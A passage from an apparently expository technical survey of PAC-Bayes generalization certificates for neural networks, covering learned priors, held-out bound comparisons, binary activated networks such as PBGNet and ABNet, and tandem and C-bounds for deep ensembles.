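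Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues also tried multiplying the KL in the objective by a small factor, so that Q could move further from the prior. For the convolutional network with a random prior, this reduced the randomised network's test error from 5.1% to 3.1% but raised its certificate from 0.2165 to 0.2824, because the certificate has to include the full KL.

The published certificates for learned priors do not quite fit the split-sample formula. For the convolutional network, a training error of 0.0127 and a certificate of 0.0155 imply a budget of 0.00027, but with 30,000 images the logarithmic term alone is 0.00032. The figures do fit if n is the full 60,000, and the CIFAR-10 figures show the same pattern. With n = 30,000 and the same Q and training error, the two MNIST certificates would be about 0.032 and 0.017, still a large improvement on the random prior.

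### Results on CIFAR-10

For CIFAR-10, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues used convolutional networks with 9, 13 and 15 layers and between 6 and 13 million weights. They learned the prior on 25,000 or 35,000 of the 50,000 training images. The test errors in this table are for the randomised network, except in the third column, which gives the error of the single network at the centre of the prior.

| Layers | Images for the prior | Test error, prior network | Certificate, classic | Test error, classic | Certificate, lambda | Test error, lambda |
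|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 25,000 | 0.2518 | 0.2901 | 0.2537 | 0.3730 | 0.2307 |
| 9 | 35,000 | 0.2169 | 0.2377 | 0.2161 | 0.3128 | 0.2081 |
| 13 | 25,000 | 0.1914 | 0.2127 | 0.1880 | 0.2737 | 0.1740 |
| 13 | 35,000 | 0.1587 | 0.1758 | 0.1588 | 0.2177 | 0.1541 |
| 15 | 25,000 | 0.1688 | 0.1954 | 0.1686 | 0.2707 | 0.1618 |
| 15 | 35,000 | 0.1490 | 0.1667 | 0.1475 | 0.2121 | 0.1437 |

The classic objective gives the best certificate, 0.1667, compared with 0.1806 for the quadratic objective with the same network and prior. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues attribute such cases to Pinsker's inequality being stronger above 1/4. This can't be the whole explanation, because both objectives used the bounded cross-entropy, whose certificates stayed below 0.13. A more likely cause is the classic objective's heavier penalty on the KL, which kept Q almost at the prior, with a KL of 0.0003 per example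 against 0.0028 for the quadratic objective.

The KL was also generally smaller for the deeper networks, even though it sums over more weights. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues suggest that individual updates are shorter in a higher-dimensional space. Picard-Weibel and colleagues suggest instead that there was less to gain from moving Q away from the prior, because the deeper networks already had lower errors after the first stage of training.

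### Does the learned prior do all the work?

The second stage of training lowered the 15-layer network's error from 14.90% to 14.75% with the classic objective and 35,000 images for the prior. On MNIST, the convolutional network's error was 1.04% before and after this stage. García-Pérez and colleagues conclude that on harder tasks such as CIFAR-10, using a learned prior amounts to an ordinary split into training and test data with PAC-Bayes theory added.

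*PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization* (2022) suggests comparing the PAC-Bayes bound with a Hoeffding bound for the single network at the centre of the prior, computed from its error on the images that did not train it. The Hoeffding bound has no KL term. If the PAC-Bayes bound is not clearly lower, it shows only that the prior network already had a low error on held-out data.

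Picard-Weibel and colleagues made a similar comparison for fourteen published certificates, using the Chernoff bound in place of Hoeffding's inequality. They did not have the prior networks' errors on the held-out part of the training data, so they used the reported test errors. The held-out bound was tighter than the certificate in thirteen cases. For example, if the fully connected MNIST network's error on its 30,000 held-out images equalled its test error of 0.0202, the Chernoff bound would be 0.0224, compared with a PAC-Bayes certificate of 0.0279. The exact binomial bound would be about 0.022. For the convolutional network, the Chernoff bound computed in the same way is 0.0120 and the certificate is 0.0155.

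For the best CIFAR-10 network, the held-out bound is 0.1560 and the PAC-Bayes certificate is 0.1667. Picard-Weibel and colleagues assumed 18,000 held-out images where the original experiment had 15,000, but correcting this raises the held-out bound only to about 0.157. The PAC-Bayes certificate was lower in only one of the fourteen comparisons, on a dataset of electricity prices, where it was 0.223 and the held-out bound was 0.229.

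The held-out bound also has the advantage of applying to a single deterministic network, so it requires neither random weights nor the factor of two for a majority vote.

PAC-Bayes rarely beats the Chernoff bound here because its budget has a larger numerator. At a confidence of 0.965 with 30,000 images, the Chernoff numerator is ln(1/δ), about 3.4, while the PAC-Bayes numerator is 9.2 even if the KL is zero. To match the Chernoff bound of 1.20% for the convolutional network at zero KL, Q would need an error of about 0.94% on the held-out images, compared with the 1.04% assumed for the prior network. Moving Q away from the prior increases the KL, so the error would have to be lower still.

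Picard-Weibel and colleagues also proved that, for a simple version of Catoni's bound to give a certificate of 1.5% with 60,000 examples, the prior must give a probability of at least 5 × 10⁻¹² to networks with a training error of at most 1.65%. They compare this with an imaginary prior that sorts the digits perfectly into twenty clusters but labels the clusters at random, which would reach such an error with a probability of only 2 × 10⁻²⁰. The threshold depends heavily on the bound. The PAC-Bayes-kl theorem is much less demanding when training errors are rare. With no training errors, it would allow a KL of about 900, and so a prior probability of about e⁻⁹⁰⁰.

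### Replies to the objection

PAC-Bayes can use the remaining images both to improve the predictor and to certify it, whereas a held-out bound covers only the prior network. On CIFAR-10, with 25,000 images for the prior, training with the lambda objective reduced the error from 25.2% to 23.1% for the 9-layer network and from 16.9% to 16.2% for the 15-layer one. This objective improved the predictor most in these experiments, but its certificates were poor. They were 0.373 and 0.271, while held-out bounds for the prior networks would be about 0.26 and 0.175. The objective with the best certificate left the predictor almost unchanged.

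This objection applies to priors so good that little remains to be learned, not to PAC-Bayes itself. Picard-Weibel and colleagues themselves give an example with 500 data points and two predictors, one that makes no errors on them and one that is wrong half the time. A prior that weights them equally has an average training error of 25%, yet the best posterior gets a certificate of 6.2%. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues likewise found that the second stage of training greatly improved the result when they had trained the prior for only one or two passes through the data.

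*On the role of data in PAC-Bayes bounds* (2020) replies that a held-out bound cannot explain why a network generalises, because it only measures that it does. A bound with a learned prior can be part of an explanation if we can show that training on part of the data leads to nearly the same distribution as training on all of it. The paper also observes that a learned prior can give a tighter bound than the best prior that depends only on the true distribution of the data. The argument about explanation does not help someone who only wants the lowest valid bound for a deployed network.

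A more practical reply makes the prior's training data count towards the bound as well. Seldin describes the ordinary split as leaky, since a prior trained on 30,000 images gets no more credit for the size of its sample than one trained on 30. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Recursive PAC-Bayes*, write the Gibbs risk of Q as

R(Q) = [ R(Q) − γR(P) ] + γR(P),

where R(P) is the Gibbs risk of the learned prior and γ is a constant, 1/2 in their experiments. The learned prior P is itself a posterior relative to an earlier prior that used no data. A PAC-Bayes bound on R(P) can therefore use the whole sample, including the part that trained P. Only the difference in brackets has to rely on the second part of the sample. If Q and P tend to err on the same images, this difference varies little from image to image, and a bound that takes advantage of low variance can be tight. The same step can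 then be applied to R(P), and so on through a chain of priors.

On MNIST, Wu and colleagues used a chain of eight distributions, the first trained on 469 images and the last on 30,000 new ones. The bound fell from 0.612 for the first to 0.158 for the last. Up to rounding, the final value is the sum of 0.074 for the difference and half the previous bound of 0.166. In the same set-up, an ordinary learned prior and a random prior gave bounds of 0.408 and 0.457, respectively. With only two distributions, the recursive bound was 0.321, worse than the 0.192 from an earlier method that compares Q with a single reference network.

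These networks were much less accurate than those of Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues. The one with the ordinary learned prior had a test error of 37%, against 2% in the 2021 experiments. The results show that recursion helps when a single split of the data gives a poor prior, but not whether it would improve a certificate of 0.0279, where errors are already rare and half of the data is enough to learn a good prior.

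### Certificates in 2025 and 2026

Later certificates for randomised networks still depend on learned priors. Picard-Weibel and colleagues credit Clerico, Deligiannidis and Doucet with tightening the 2021 results in 2022, again by splitting the data. *Bound to Disagree* reports a certificate of 14.0% on CIFAR-10 for a ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer image network, with a test error of 11.3%. On MNIST, its certificate is 2.28% and the test error is 0.8%. That certificate is higher than the 1.55% reported in 2021, but it holds with 99% confidence, and the experiment set aside more than a quarter of the training images for other purposes.

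The KL was 1.6 on CIFAR-10 and 4.7 on MNIST, less than the logarithmic term of about 10. Q had therefore barely moved from the prior, as the critics would expect. *Bound to Disagree* used these randomised networks as stand-ins to certify a separate, ordinary network, by adding a bound on how often the two disagree. The resulting bounds were 4.8% on MNIST and 28.1% on CIFAR-10. Stand-ins trained on a random part of the data and certified with a plain held-out bound gave 1.8% and 17.4%. Part of the difference comes from the random weights, which make a stand-in disagree more often with the ordinary network.

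Without learned priors, the certificates are much higher. García-Pérez and colleagues differentiated the kl inverse directly instead of a closed-form bound. They also rescaled the gradient of the cross-entropy to match the 0-1 loss, after finding that the two losses were roughly proportional during training. After they also tuned the weight of the KL, all their objectives gave a certificate of 0.315 on MNIST with a fully connected network. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues had obtained almost the same value with the quadratic objective, so better objectives alone seem unlikely to lower it much further. On CIFAR-10, where guessing among the ten classes gives an error of 0.9, their best certificate was 0.738, for a network with about 10,000 weights. A network with about 316,000 weights still reached 0.758, but the bounds became vacuous for larger models.

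Using distributions over data instead of weights may help more. *Dimension-Free PAC-Bayes Generalization for Deep Neural Networks via Dirichlet Processes* takes this approach and reports MNIST certificates between 8.8% and 10.3% using all 60,000 training images. The weight-space bounds it uses for comparison exceed 100% for networks with more than about 100,000 weights. This comparison overstates the difference between the approaches, because Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues certified 31.6% for a network with 838,000 weights and a random prior by optimising Q for the bound.

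On CIFAR-10, certificates for ordinary trained networks are now lower than those for randomised ones. *Escaping Parameter Space* (2026) reports 13.0% for a ResNet-18 and 12.4% for the deeper ResNet-50, without modifying either network. Its best MNIST certificate is 2.6%. The method trains on five splits of the data and also uses the images of the standard test set.

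## Binary activated networks: computing the expected output exactly

Dziugaite and Roy, like Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues, could not compute the average output of their random networks, so they trained and evaluated them by sampling weights. Letarte and colleagues chose an architecture for which this average has an exact formula. In their binary activated networks, every neuron outputs +1 or −1, while the weights remain real numbers. Q is a Gaussian with variance 1 centred on the learned mean weights. Ordinary gradient descent can train the average of these networks over Q, although it cannot train an individual one.

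### One hidden layer

Suppose the network has d hidden units, and unit i has mean weights wᵢ. On its own, each unit is a linear classifier with Gaussian weights, so it outputs +1 with probability

pᵢ = Φ( wᵢ·x / ‖x‖ ),

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. The weights of different units are independent, so for a fixed input x their signs are independent too. A pattern s of d signs therefore has a probability Ψₛ(x), which is the product of pᵢ over the units with sign +1 and 1 − pᵢ over the units with sign −1.

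The output neuron is another linear classifier, and its input is the pattern s, a vector of length √d. If its mean weights are v, its expected output for a given pattern is erf( v·s / √(2d) ). Averaging over the patterns gives the expected output of the whole network:

F(x) = the sum, over all 2ᵈ patterns s, of Ψₛ(x) · erf( v·s / √(2d) ).

The average over Q is an integral over all weights. It reduces to a finite sum because the output neuron receives only the signs, so all hidden weights that produce the same pattern of signs can be grouped together.

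For example, suppose there are two hidden units, with w₁·x/‖x‖ = 1 and w₂·x/‖x‖ = −0.3, and let v = (1, 1.5). Then p₁ = 0.841 and p₂ = 0.382.

| Hidden signs | Probability | Expected output for this pattern | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1, +1 | 0.321 | 0.923 | 0.297 |
| +1, −1 | 0.520 | −0.276 | −0.144 |
| −1, +1 | 0.061 | 0.276 | 0.017 |
| −1, −1 | 0.098 | −0.923 | −0.090 |

Before rounding, the products add up to 0.079. The randomised network therefore outputs +1 with probability 0.54, and the majority vote is +1.

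The mean-weight network gives the opposite answer. Its hidden signs are +1 and −1, so its output is the sign of 1 − 1.5, which is −1. It uses only the most probable pattern, where the output neuron is only somewhat more likely to be −1 than +1. The pattern with two positive signs is less probable, but it makes the output neuron +1 almost always.

### Why the average is trainable

A small change in the weights of a single network with sign activations usually leaves its output unchanged, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. The expected output F varies smoothly with the mean weights, so gradient descent can be applied to it. If w₂·x/‖x‖ in the example rises from −0.3 to −0.2, the mean-weight network still outputs −1, but p₂ rises from 0.382 to 0.421 and F from 0.079 to 0.126.

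If the correct label is +1, the linear loss of F is (1 − 0.079)/2 = 0.46, which is the probability that the randomised network is wrong. The two are equal for any networks that output plus or minus one, so the average linear loss of F is r(Q) on the training data and the Gibbs risk on new examples.

Letarte and colleagues could therefore train on the PAC-Bayes-kl bound, in its equivalent Catoni form, without replacing the error rate with another loss. They called their algorithm PBGNet (PAC-Bayesian Binary Gradient Network).

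A bound of B on the linear loss also bounds the error rate of the randomised network by B. The bound doubles to 2B only for predictions made with the sign of F.

### Sampling patterns instead of weights

The sum has 1,024 terms for ten hidden units, about a million for twenty and about 10³⁰ for a hundred. Letarte and colleagues report that a single layer of twenty units used about 10 gigabytes of memory.

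For wider layers, they estimated the expected output by sampling. For each input, they drew T patterns s of hidden signs, setting each sign to +1 with probability pᵢ, and averaged erf( v·s / √(2d) ) over the draws. Each draw takes one random number per hidden unit, whereas drawing the weights would take one per weight.

Differentiating the sampled average gives the right gradient for the output weights but zero for the hidden weights, because the drawn patterns are fixed signs. For the hidden weights, they multiplied each pattern's output by the derivative of the logarithm of that pattern's probability. This is a form of REINFORCE, a standard gradient estimator for random discrete choices. They tried sample sizes T from 10 to 10,000 and found that a smaller sample helped training on some tasks.

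### Deeper networks and the tree

With two hidden layers, all units of the second layer receive the same pattern from the first, so their signs are no longer independent. The direct formula for the expected output sums over every combination of a first-layer and a second-layer pattern. With ten units per layer, this sum has about a million terms for two layers and about a billion for three.

Letarte and colleagues avoided this by turning the network into a tree. They gave each second-layer unit its own copy of the first layer, and continued in the same way up to the output. All copies of a unit have the same mean weights, so the tree computes the same function as the original network when there is no noise. Each copy draws its random weights separately, which makes the units within a layer independent, so their expected outputs can be computed from just the expected outputs of the layer below.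 For two layers of ten units, this takes 2,048 terms instead of about a million.

The independent copies also change the expected output. Suppose a first-layer unit outputs +1 with probability 0.8, three second-layer units copy its sign, and the output neuron takes their majority. Suppose also that the weights above the first layer are so large that their noise hardly matters. In the original network, the three units always agree, so the output is +1 with probability 0.8 and the expected output is 0.6. In the tree, the three units copy independent signs, so their majority is +1 with probability 0.896 and the expected output is 0.792.

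With two or more hidden layers, the distribution Q in the theorem is therefore a distribution over trees. The certificate bounds the error of a randomly drawn tree, and twice the certificate bounds the error of the sign of the trees' average output. Neither bound applies to the average output of the original network.

The tree also raises the KL, since every copy of a weight counts separately:

KL = ½ · the sum, over the layers k, of mₖ‖Wₖ − Uₖ‖².

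Here Wₖ and Uₖ are the mean weights of layer k under Q and P, and mₖ is the product of the widths of all layers above k. With one hidden layer, every factor is 1. With three hidden layers of ten units, a change to the first layer carries 100 times the penalty of the same change to the third, and with layers of a hundred units, 10,000 times. Letarte and colleagues remark that this weighting matches the practice of fine-tuning, in which people adapt a trained network to a new task mainly by adjusting its last layer.

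### Results on six tasks

The experiments covered six binary tasks. Ads is a set of 3,279 possible web advertisements, Adult is the census dataset, and the other four come from MNIST. The bound was used to select among networks with one to three hidden layers of 10, 50 or 100 units. It held with 95% confidence, using a union bound over the nine architectures. The prior was centred at the random initial weights. In a second version, the prior was learned in 20 passes over half of the training data, and the bound was computed on the other half.

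| Task | Test error, tanh network | Test error, PBGNet | Linear-loss bound | Doubled, for 0-1 error | Test error, pre-trained | Linear-loss bound, pre-trained | Doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ads | 0.035 | 0.168 | 0.205 | 0.410 | 0.033 | 0.060 | 0.120 |
| Adult | 0.152 | 0.163 | 0.214 | 0.428 | 0.154 | 0.164 | 0.328 |
| 1 against 7 | 0.004 | 0.007 | 0.040 | 0.080 | 0.004 | 0.010 | 0.020 |
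| 4 against 9 | 0.013 | 0.040 | 0.139 | 0.278 | 0.017 | 0.028 | 0.056 |
| 5 against 6 | 0.013 | 0.025 | 0.090 | 0.180 | 0.009 | 0.018 | 0.036 |
| 0–4 against 5–9 | 0.018 | 0.052 | 0.160 | 0.320 | 0.027 | 0.033 | 0.066 |

The test errors are for the sign of the expected output, so they should be compared with the doubled bounds. For 1 against 7, the training error of the sign was 0.5%. The bound and the KL of 164 imply a linear loss of about 1.1%, which is higher because many correct outputs are not close to plus or minus one. The complexity term raises this to 4.0%, and doubling gives 8.0%.

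On Ads, PBGNet seems to have labelled nothing as an advertisement. Its training and test errors total about 460, roughly the number of advertisements in the dataset. With a fixed architecture of one layer of ten units, the average test error over twenty splits was lower (11.9%), but the average bound was higher (0.218). With only 2,459 training examples, the bound favoured a predictor that seems to have learned almost nothing.

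On the other five tasks, selecting by the bound gave a single hidden layer of ten units, for which the tree and the original network are identical. Without the bound in the objective, training on 0–4 against 5–9 led to three layers of a hundred units and a test error of 1.9%. The KL divergence for that tree was 98.8 million, too large for any bound to be useful.

Pre-training improved both the errors and the bounds, but the earlier objection to learned priors applies here too. The KL after the second stage was between 0.09 and 1.94, so Q had hardly moved from the prior. If the pre-trained predictor for 1 against 7 also misclassified 0.4% of the half of the images not used to train it, the Chernoff bound, with an allowance for the nine architectures, would be about 0.7%. That bound would apply directly to the sign of the expected output, for which the PAC-Bayes bound is 2.0%. Some of the pre-trained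 certificates also concern trees, since the selected networks had three hidden layers for Ads and Adult and two for 0–4 against 5–9.

### Averaging only the last layer

Biggs and Guedj (2020), in *Differentiable PAC-Bayes Objectives with Partially Aggregated Neural Networks*, dropped the tree and computed the exact average over only the last layer's weights. Their networks also end in a sign activation, but the layers below can have any structure. If those layers produce the vector a, the average output over the Gaussian weights of the last layer is erf( v·a / (√2‖a‖) ). Sampling the lower layers and averaging this value over the draws then estimates the network's expected output.

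Biggs and Guedj proved that this estimate never has a higher variance than one that also draws the output weights. In the two-unit example, the variance of a single draw falls from 0.99 to 0.40. If the hidden units are smooth or piecewise linear, the estimate also lets gradients pass through the lower layers in the usual way, which the final sign would otherwise prevent. For networks made only of sign units, they sampled one pattern per layer, each depending on the pattern below it. This estimates the average output of the original network, so the KL term has no extra factors.

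They tested the method on distinguishing digits 0–4 from 5–9, using all 60,000 training images and layers of 100 units. They again centred the prior at the random initial weights.

| Hidden units | Hidden layers | Certified predictor | Certificate for 0-1 error | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign, PBGNet | 1 | Sign of expected output | 40.8% | 5.3% |
| Sign | 3 | Randomised network | 21.7% | 8.7% |
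| Sigmoid | 3 | Randomised network | 18.8% | 7.9% |
| ReLU | 3 | Randomised network | 15.5% | 6.5% |

Biggs and Guedj describe their bound as twice as tight as the one for PBGNet, but most of the difference comes from certifying a different predictor. Halving PBGNet's 40.8% gives a certificate of 20.4% for its randomised network, slightly better than the 21.7% for three layers of sign units. The majority vote over the ReLU networks has a certificate of 31.0%. For the same kind of predictor, the improvement comes from the sigmoid and ReLU units, which PBGNet cannot use. PBGNet was also at a disadvantage because its width was fixed at a hundred units, whereas Letarte and colleagues had obtained their linear-loss bound of 0.160 with ten.

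Reducing the variance mattered for training. When Biggs and Guedj sampled the output weights as well and used REINFORCE throughout, the bounds were vacuous and the test errors were 25.4% for sign units and 17.9% for ReLU units. The KL was above 13,000 in both cases, but below 4,000 for the three-layer networks in the table. In the journal version, Biggs and Guedj (2021) suggest that less noisy gradients let training settle closer to the initial weights, which keeps the KL small.

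### The exact average of a deep network

The exact average of a deep network can be computed with less computation than the direct sum requires. *PAC-Bayesian Learning of Aggregated Binary Activated Neural Networks with Probabilities over Representations* (Fortier-Dubois, Leblanc and colleagues, 2021) does this for narrow networks, without the tree. Its algorithm, ABNet, stores the probability of every pattern of signs in a layer, not just the expected sign of each unit. Multiplying these probabilities by a table of transition probabilities gives those of the next layer. The stored probabilities include the dependence between units, so the result is the true average. Every layer also has the same weight in the KL.

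The table for two layers of width d has 2ᵈ × 2ᵈ entries, so the amount of computation grows exponentially with the width but only linearly with the depth. The paper's implementation ran out of memory above a width of 13.

The transition tables depend on the weights but not on the input, so they can be multiplied once after training to give one fixed number for each first-layer pattern. The average output of a network of any depth is therefore a single sum over first-layer patterns, with the same form as the formula for one hidden layer. The KL must still be computed from the weights of the deep network, because the fixed numbers do not determine it.

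Fortier-Dubois and colleagues repeated the six tasks with narrow networks. ABNet and PBGNet had the same bounds on five of them. On the sixth, 0–4 against 5–9, selecting the architecture by its bound gave ABNet three layers of four units, with a linear-loss bound of 0.162 (0.324 when doubled) and a test error of 5.8%. It gave PBGNet one layer of eight units, with a linear-loss bound of 0.186 (0.372 when doubled) and a test error of 9.2%. With up to eight hidden layers, PBGNet's bounds rose sharply while ABNet's remained fairly stable.

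For wider networks, they drew a fixed number of patterns uniformly at random and rescaled their probabilities to sum to one. With a hundred units per layer, such a sample will almost certainly miss the probable patterns, so the predictor need not be close to the average the theorem covers. On 0–4 against 5–9, this version did worse than PBGNet, with a bound of 0.187 compared with 0.167.

Depth did not lower the best bound on this task. ABNet's 0.162 is almost the same as the 0.160 that Letarte and colleagues obtained with one layer of ten units. Dziugaite and Roy's certificate for a randomised network with 600 hidden units was 0.161, and Biggs and Guedj reached 0.155 with ReLU units. The training sets differed slightly in size, but all four priors were centred at random initial weights. Exact averaging removes the surrogate loss and much of the sampling noise from training, but it does not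 seem to reduce how much such a prior loosens the bound.

### Later work on sign and erf units

Leblanc and Germain (2022), in *Seeking Interpretability and Explainability in Binary Activated Neural Networks*, turned from averages of networks to single networks. They built small networks one neuron at a time for regression on tabular data, to make the predictions easy to interpret.

The erf formula also lets us treat a fixed network with one hidden layer of erf units as a majority vote, because each erf unit is the average of a random sign unit. In *Non-Vacuous Generalisation Bounds for Shallow Neural Networks*, Biggs and Guedj (2022) used this to obtain non-trivial bounds for networks with deterministic weights, trained with ordinary SGD on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of clothing images.

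A common way to train a single sign network is the straight-through estimator, which computes gradients as if the sign function were the identity. Ying (2026), in *Stability and Generalization of Straight-Through Estimators for Training Two-Layer Quantized Neural Networks*, analyses it by measuring how much the trained network changes when one training example changes. For networks with one hidden layer, trained from zero weights in a regime where the output is saturated, the procedure is exactly stochastic gradient descent on a convex loss. If the classes are separable with margin γ, a network picked at random from a single pass through the data has an expected excess error of order R²/(γ²n), where R measures the size of the inputs. Ying also proves a corresponding bound for a majority vote. These results describe how the error, averaged over samples, shrinks as n grows, whereas a PAC-Bayes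 certificate gives a numerical bound for one trained predictor at a stated confidence.

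## Deep ensembles weighted by their joint errors

A deep ensemble is a set of networks with the same architecture, trained separately from different random initial weights and then combined. Q is then a short list of voting weights, one per network, instead of a Gaussian over weight vectors. The ensemble usually makes fewer errors than its members because some of their errors cancel in the vote. The factor-two bound does not account for this cancellation, but a bound based on how often two networks err together does.

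### What the Gibbs risk leaves out

The Gibbs risk is an average of the networks' individual error rates. Suppose ten equally weighted networks each misclassify a tenth of the inputs. If each fails on a different tenth, each input gets only one wrong vote, and the ensemble is always right. If all ten fail on the same tenth, the ensemble is wrong 10% of the time. The Gibbs risk is 0.10 in both cases, so any bound that uses only the Gibbs risk is the same for both.

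The missing information is how much the errors overlap. Masegosa and colleagues measure this with the tandem loss, the probability that two networks drawn independently from Q, possibly the same one, are both wrong on a new example. In the first ensemble, both are wrong only if the two draws pick the same network and the input lies in that network's tenth, so the tandem loss is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. In the second ensemble, whenever one network is wrong they all are, so the tandem loss is 0.10.

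### Applying Markov's inequality to the square

Let e(x, y) again be the share of Q's mass on networks that misclassify x. The vote errs only if e(x, y) is at least 1/2, or equivalently if its square is at least 1/4. Markov's inequality for the square gives

risk of the vote ≤ probability that e(x, y)² ≥ 1/4 ≤ 4 · average of e(x, y)².

On a given example, two independent draws are both wrong with probability e · e. The average of e² over new examples is therefore the expected tandem loss T(Q), and

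risk of the vote ≤ 4T(Q).

This holds for any number of classes.

An example on which a share e of the networks err contributes 2e to the factor-two bound and 4e² to the tandem bound. If a tenth of the networks err, the contribution falls from 0.2 to 0.04. If all of them err, it rises from 2 to 4. The tandem bound therefore gives less weight to errors that the vote corrects and more to errors that the networks share.

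The tandem bound is lower than the factor-two bound only if T(Q) is below half the Gibbs risk. The tandem bound is 0.04 for the ten networks with separate errors and 0.40 for the ten that always err together, while the factor-two bound is 0.20 in both cases. The tandem bound is at most twice the factor-two bound, because two networks cannot both err more often than either one errs.

With two labels, the condition has a simple meaning. Two networks disagree exactly when one is right and the other wrong, which gives

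T(Q) = R(Q) − D(Q)/2,

where D(Q) is the probability that two networks drawn from Q disagree. The tandem loss is below half the Gibbs risk when the networks disagree with each other more often than they err.

### The empirical bound and its second KL

The PAC-Bayes-kl theorem also covers the tandem loss if we treat a pair of networks as a single predictor, whose loss is 1 when both members are wrong and 0 otherwise. The prior over pairs is P × P and the posterior is Q × Q. The logarithm of the ratio between the two is a sum of two terms, one for each member of the pair, and each has an average of KL(Q‖P). The KL therefore enters twice. With t(Q) for the tandem loss on the data, the bound is

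risk of the vote ≤ 4 · kl⁻¹( t(Q), [ 2KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ) ] / n ),

with probability at least 1 − δ, for all Q at once. To choose the weights, Masegosa and colleagues minimise an upper bound on this expression, the same relaxation as in the lambda objective, and they compute the final certificate with the kl inverse.

Doubling the KL would make the tandem bound much too loose for the Gaussian posteriors of the earlier sections. For Dziugaite and Roy's network T-600, the tandem bound on the majority vote's error would be about 68% even if the tandem loss were zero, whereas doubling the bound on the randomised network's error gives 32.2%.

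For a list of M trained networks, the KL is small however many parameters the networks have. If P gives each network the weight 1/M, the KL is zero for equal weights and at most ln M for any others. With 20 networks, 5,000 examples, δ = 0.05 and a measured tandem loss of 0.03, the certificate is 16.3% for equal weights and at most 17.8% for any other weights with the same tandem loss. If the networks err 10% of the time on average, the factor-two certificate for equal weights is 23.6%.

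For binary classification, unlabelled data can also help, because disagreements can be counted without labels. The bound becomes 4R(Q) − 2D(Q), with R(Q) and D(Q) estimated separately. The gain is limited because D(Q) must be large to be useful, and large averages are harder to estimate precisely than small ones. As a rule of thumb, Masegosa and colleagues expect this version to do better only if the number of unlabelled examples exceeds the square of the number of labelled ones. With 5,000 labelled examples, that means more than 25 million unlabelled ones.

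### The C-bound

An older bound uses the same two quantities more efficiently. Lacasse and colleagues introduced it in 2006, and Germain and colleagues developed it under the name C-bound. Instead of Markov's inequality it uses the Chebyshev-Cantelli inequality, which limits how often a random quantity exceeds its mean by a given amount when its variance is known. The mean of e is R(Q) and its variance is T(Q) − R(Q)². The vote errs only if e exceeds its mean by at least 1/2 − R(Q). For a Gibbs risk below 1/2, the result is

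risk of the vote ≤ ( T(Q) − R(Q)² ) / ( T(Q) − R(Q) + 1/4 ).

The table compares the three bounds for ten equally weighted networks that each misclassify a tenth of the inputs.

| Where the ten networks err | Tandem loss | Risk of the vote | Twice the Gibbs risk | Four times the tandem loss | C-bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten different tenths | 0.01 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0 |
| Five tenths, two networks on each | 0.02 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.06 |
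| Two tenths, five networks on each | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| All on the same tenth | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.36 |

In the third row, the vote ties on a fifth of the inputs, and ties count as errors. All three bounds are exact in this case.

Masegosa and colleagues prove that the C-bound is never above the tandem bound when the true values are known. The gap is widest for many weak networks with independent errors. For 1,000 such networks that each err 40% of the time, the factor-two bound is 0.80, the tandem bound is 0.64 and the C-bound is 0.023. Germain and colleagues show that, with two labels, the C-bound is at most twice the Gibbs risk exactly when the disagreement is at least as large as the Gibbs risk. In that case, no bound that uses only the Gibbs risk and the disagreement can be lower than the C-bound.

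In practice, a learner has only estimates of R(Q) and T(Q). Both appear in the C-bound's denominator, where a small error can change the bound substantially. Suppose the Gibbs risk is 0.40 and the tandem loss is 0.16, so that the C-bound is zero. If the learner can establish from the data only that the tandem loss is at most 0.17, the C-bound rises to 0.50, while the tandem bound rises from 0.64 to 0.68.

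The fraction is also awkward to minimise. Germain and colleagues minimised it with an algorithm called MinCq. According to Masegosa and colleagues, MinCq needs a set of classifiers that contains the exact opposite of each member, and it can shift weight only between a classifier and its opposite. It therefore cannot reduce the pair's joint weight, even if both classifiers are poor.

Wu, Masegosa and colleagues (2021), in *Chebyshev-Cantelli PAC-Bayes-Bennett Inequality for the Weighted Majority Vote*, remove the estimated quantities from the denominator. They apply Markov's inequality to (e − μ)² for a number μ below 1/2, which gives

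risk of the vote ≤ ( T(Q) − 2μR(Q) + μ² ) / (1/2 − μ)².

Setting μ = 0 gives the tandem bound, and the best μ gives the C-bound. The empirical version holds for all μ at once, so the learner can tune μ together with the voting weights. This version requires bounds on both T(Q) and R(Q), so the permitted failure probability is split between the two bounds.

In the paper's experiments, the new bound was about as tight as the tandem bound for random forests, which are votes over decision trees, and usually tighter for ensembles that mixed five kinds of classifier. A second version, which exploits low variance, often gave more accurate forests but looser certificates.

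### A looser bound can choose better weights

Masegosa and colleagues computed the bounds for random forests of 100 equally weighted trees on datasets with about 3,000 to 70,000 examples. The factor-two bound was the tightest on most datasets, and the tandem bound was the tightest on five. The trees often erred together, and estimating joint errors takes more data. Each tree in a random forest trains on a random sample that leaves out about a third of the examples, and its error is estimated on those left-out examples. The joint error of two trees can be estimated only on examples that neither tree trained on, which are roughly a ninth of the total.

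Using the bounds to choose the weights reversed the order. Minimising the factor-two bound lowered the certificate further but made the forest less accurate. Minimising the tandem bound kept the weight spread over many trees, and the test error typically stayed the same or, on some datasets, fell.

Hauptvogel and Igel applied this method to deep networks. They asked whether tandem weights could improve on equal weights and on Bayesian ensembles, whose members are drawn from a Bayesian posterior over a network's weights.

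### The networks need their own data

The list of networks is part of the prior, so the networks cannot be trained on the data used to compute the bound. Only the voting weights may depend on that data. This restriction matters for the tandem loss because two networks that classify all their training images correctly have zero tandem loss on those images, whatever errors they share on new ones.

Hauptvogel and Igel compare their method with earlier work by Ortega and colleagues, who trained all members jointly on a loss derived from a PAC-Bayes bound. The members then depend on the data used to compute the bound, so the guarantee no longer holds. For larger networks, joint training also did not outperform training the members separately and weighting them equally.

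When Hauptvogel and Igel trained each network on only a random sample of the training data, as in a random forest, the ensembles became less accurate on every task. With a 110-layer residual network (ResNet-110) on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, the test error rose from 20.7% to 22.9%.

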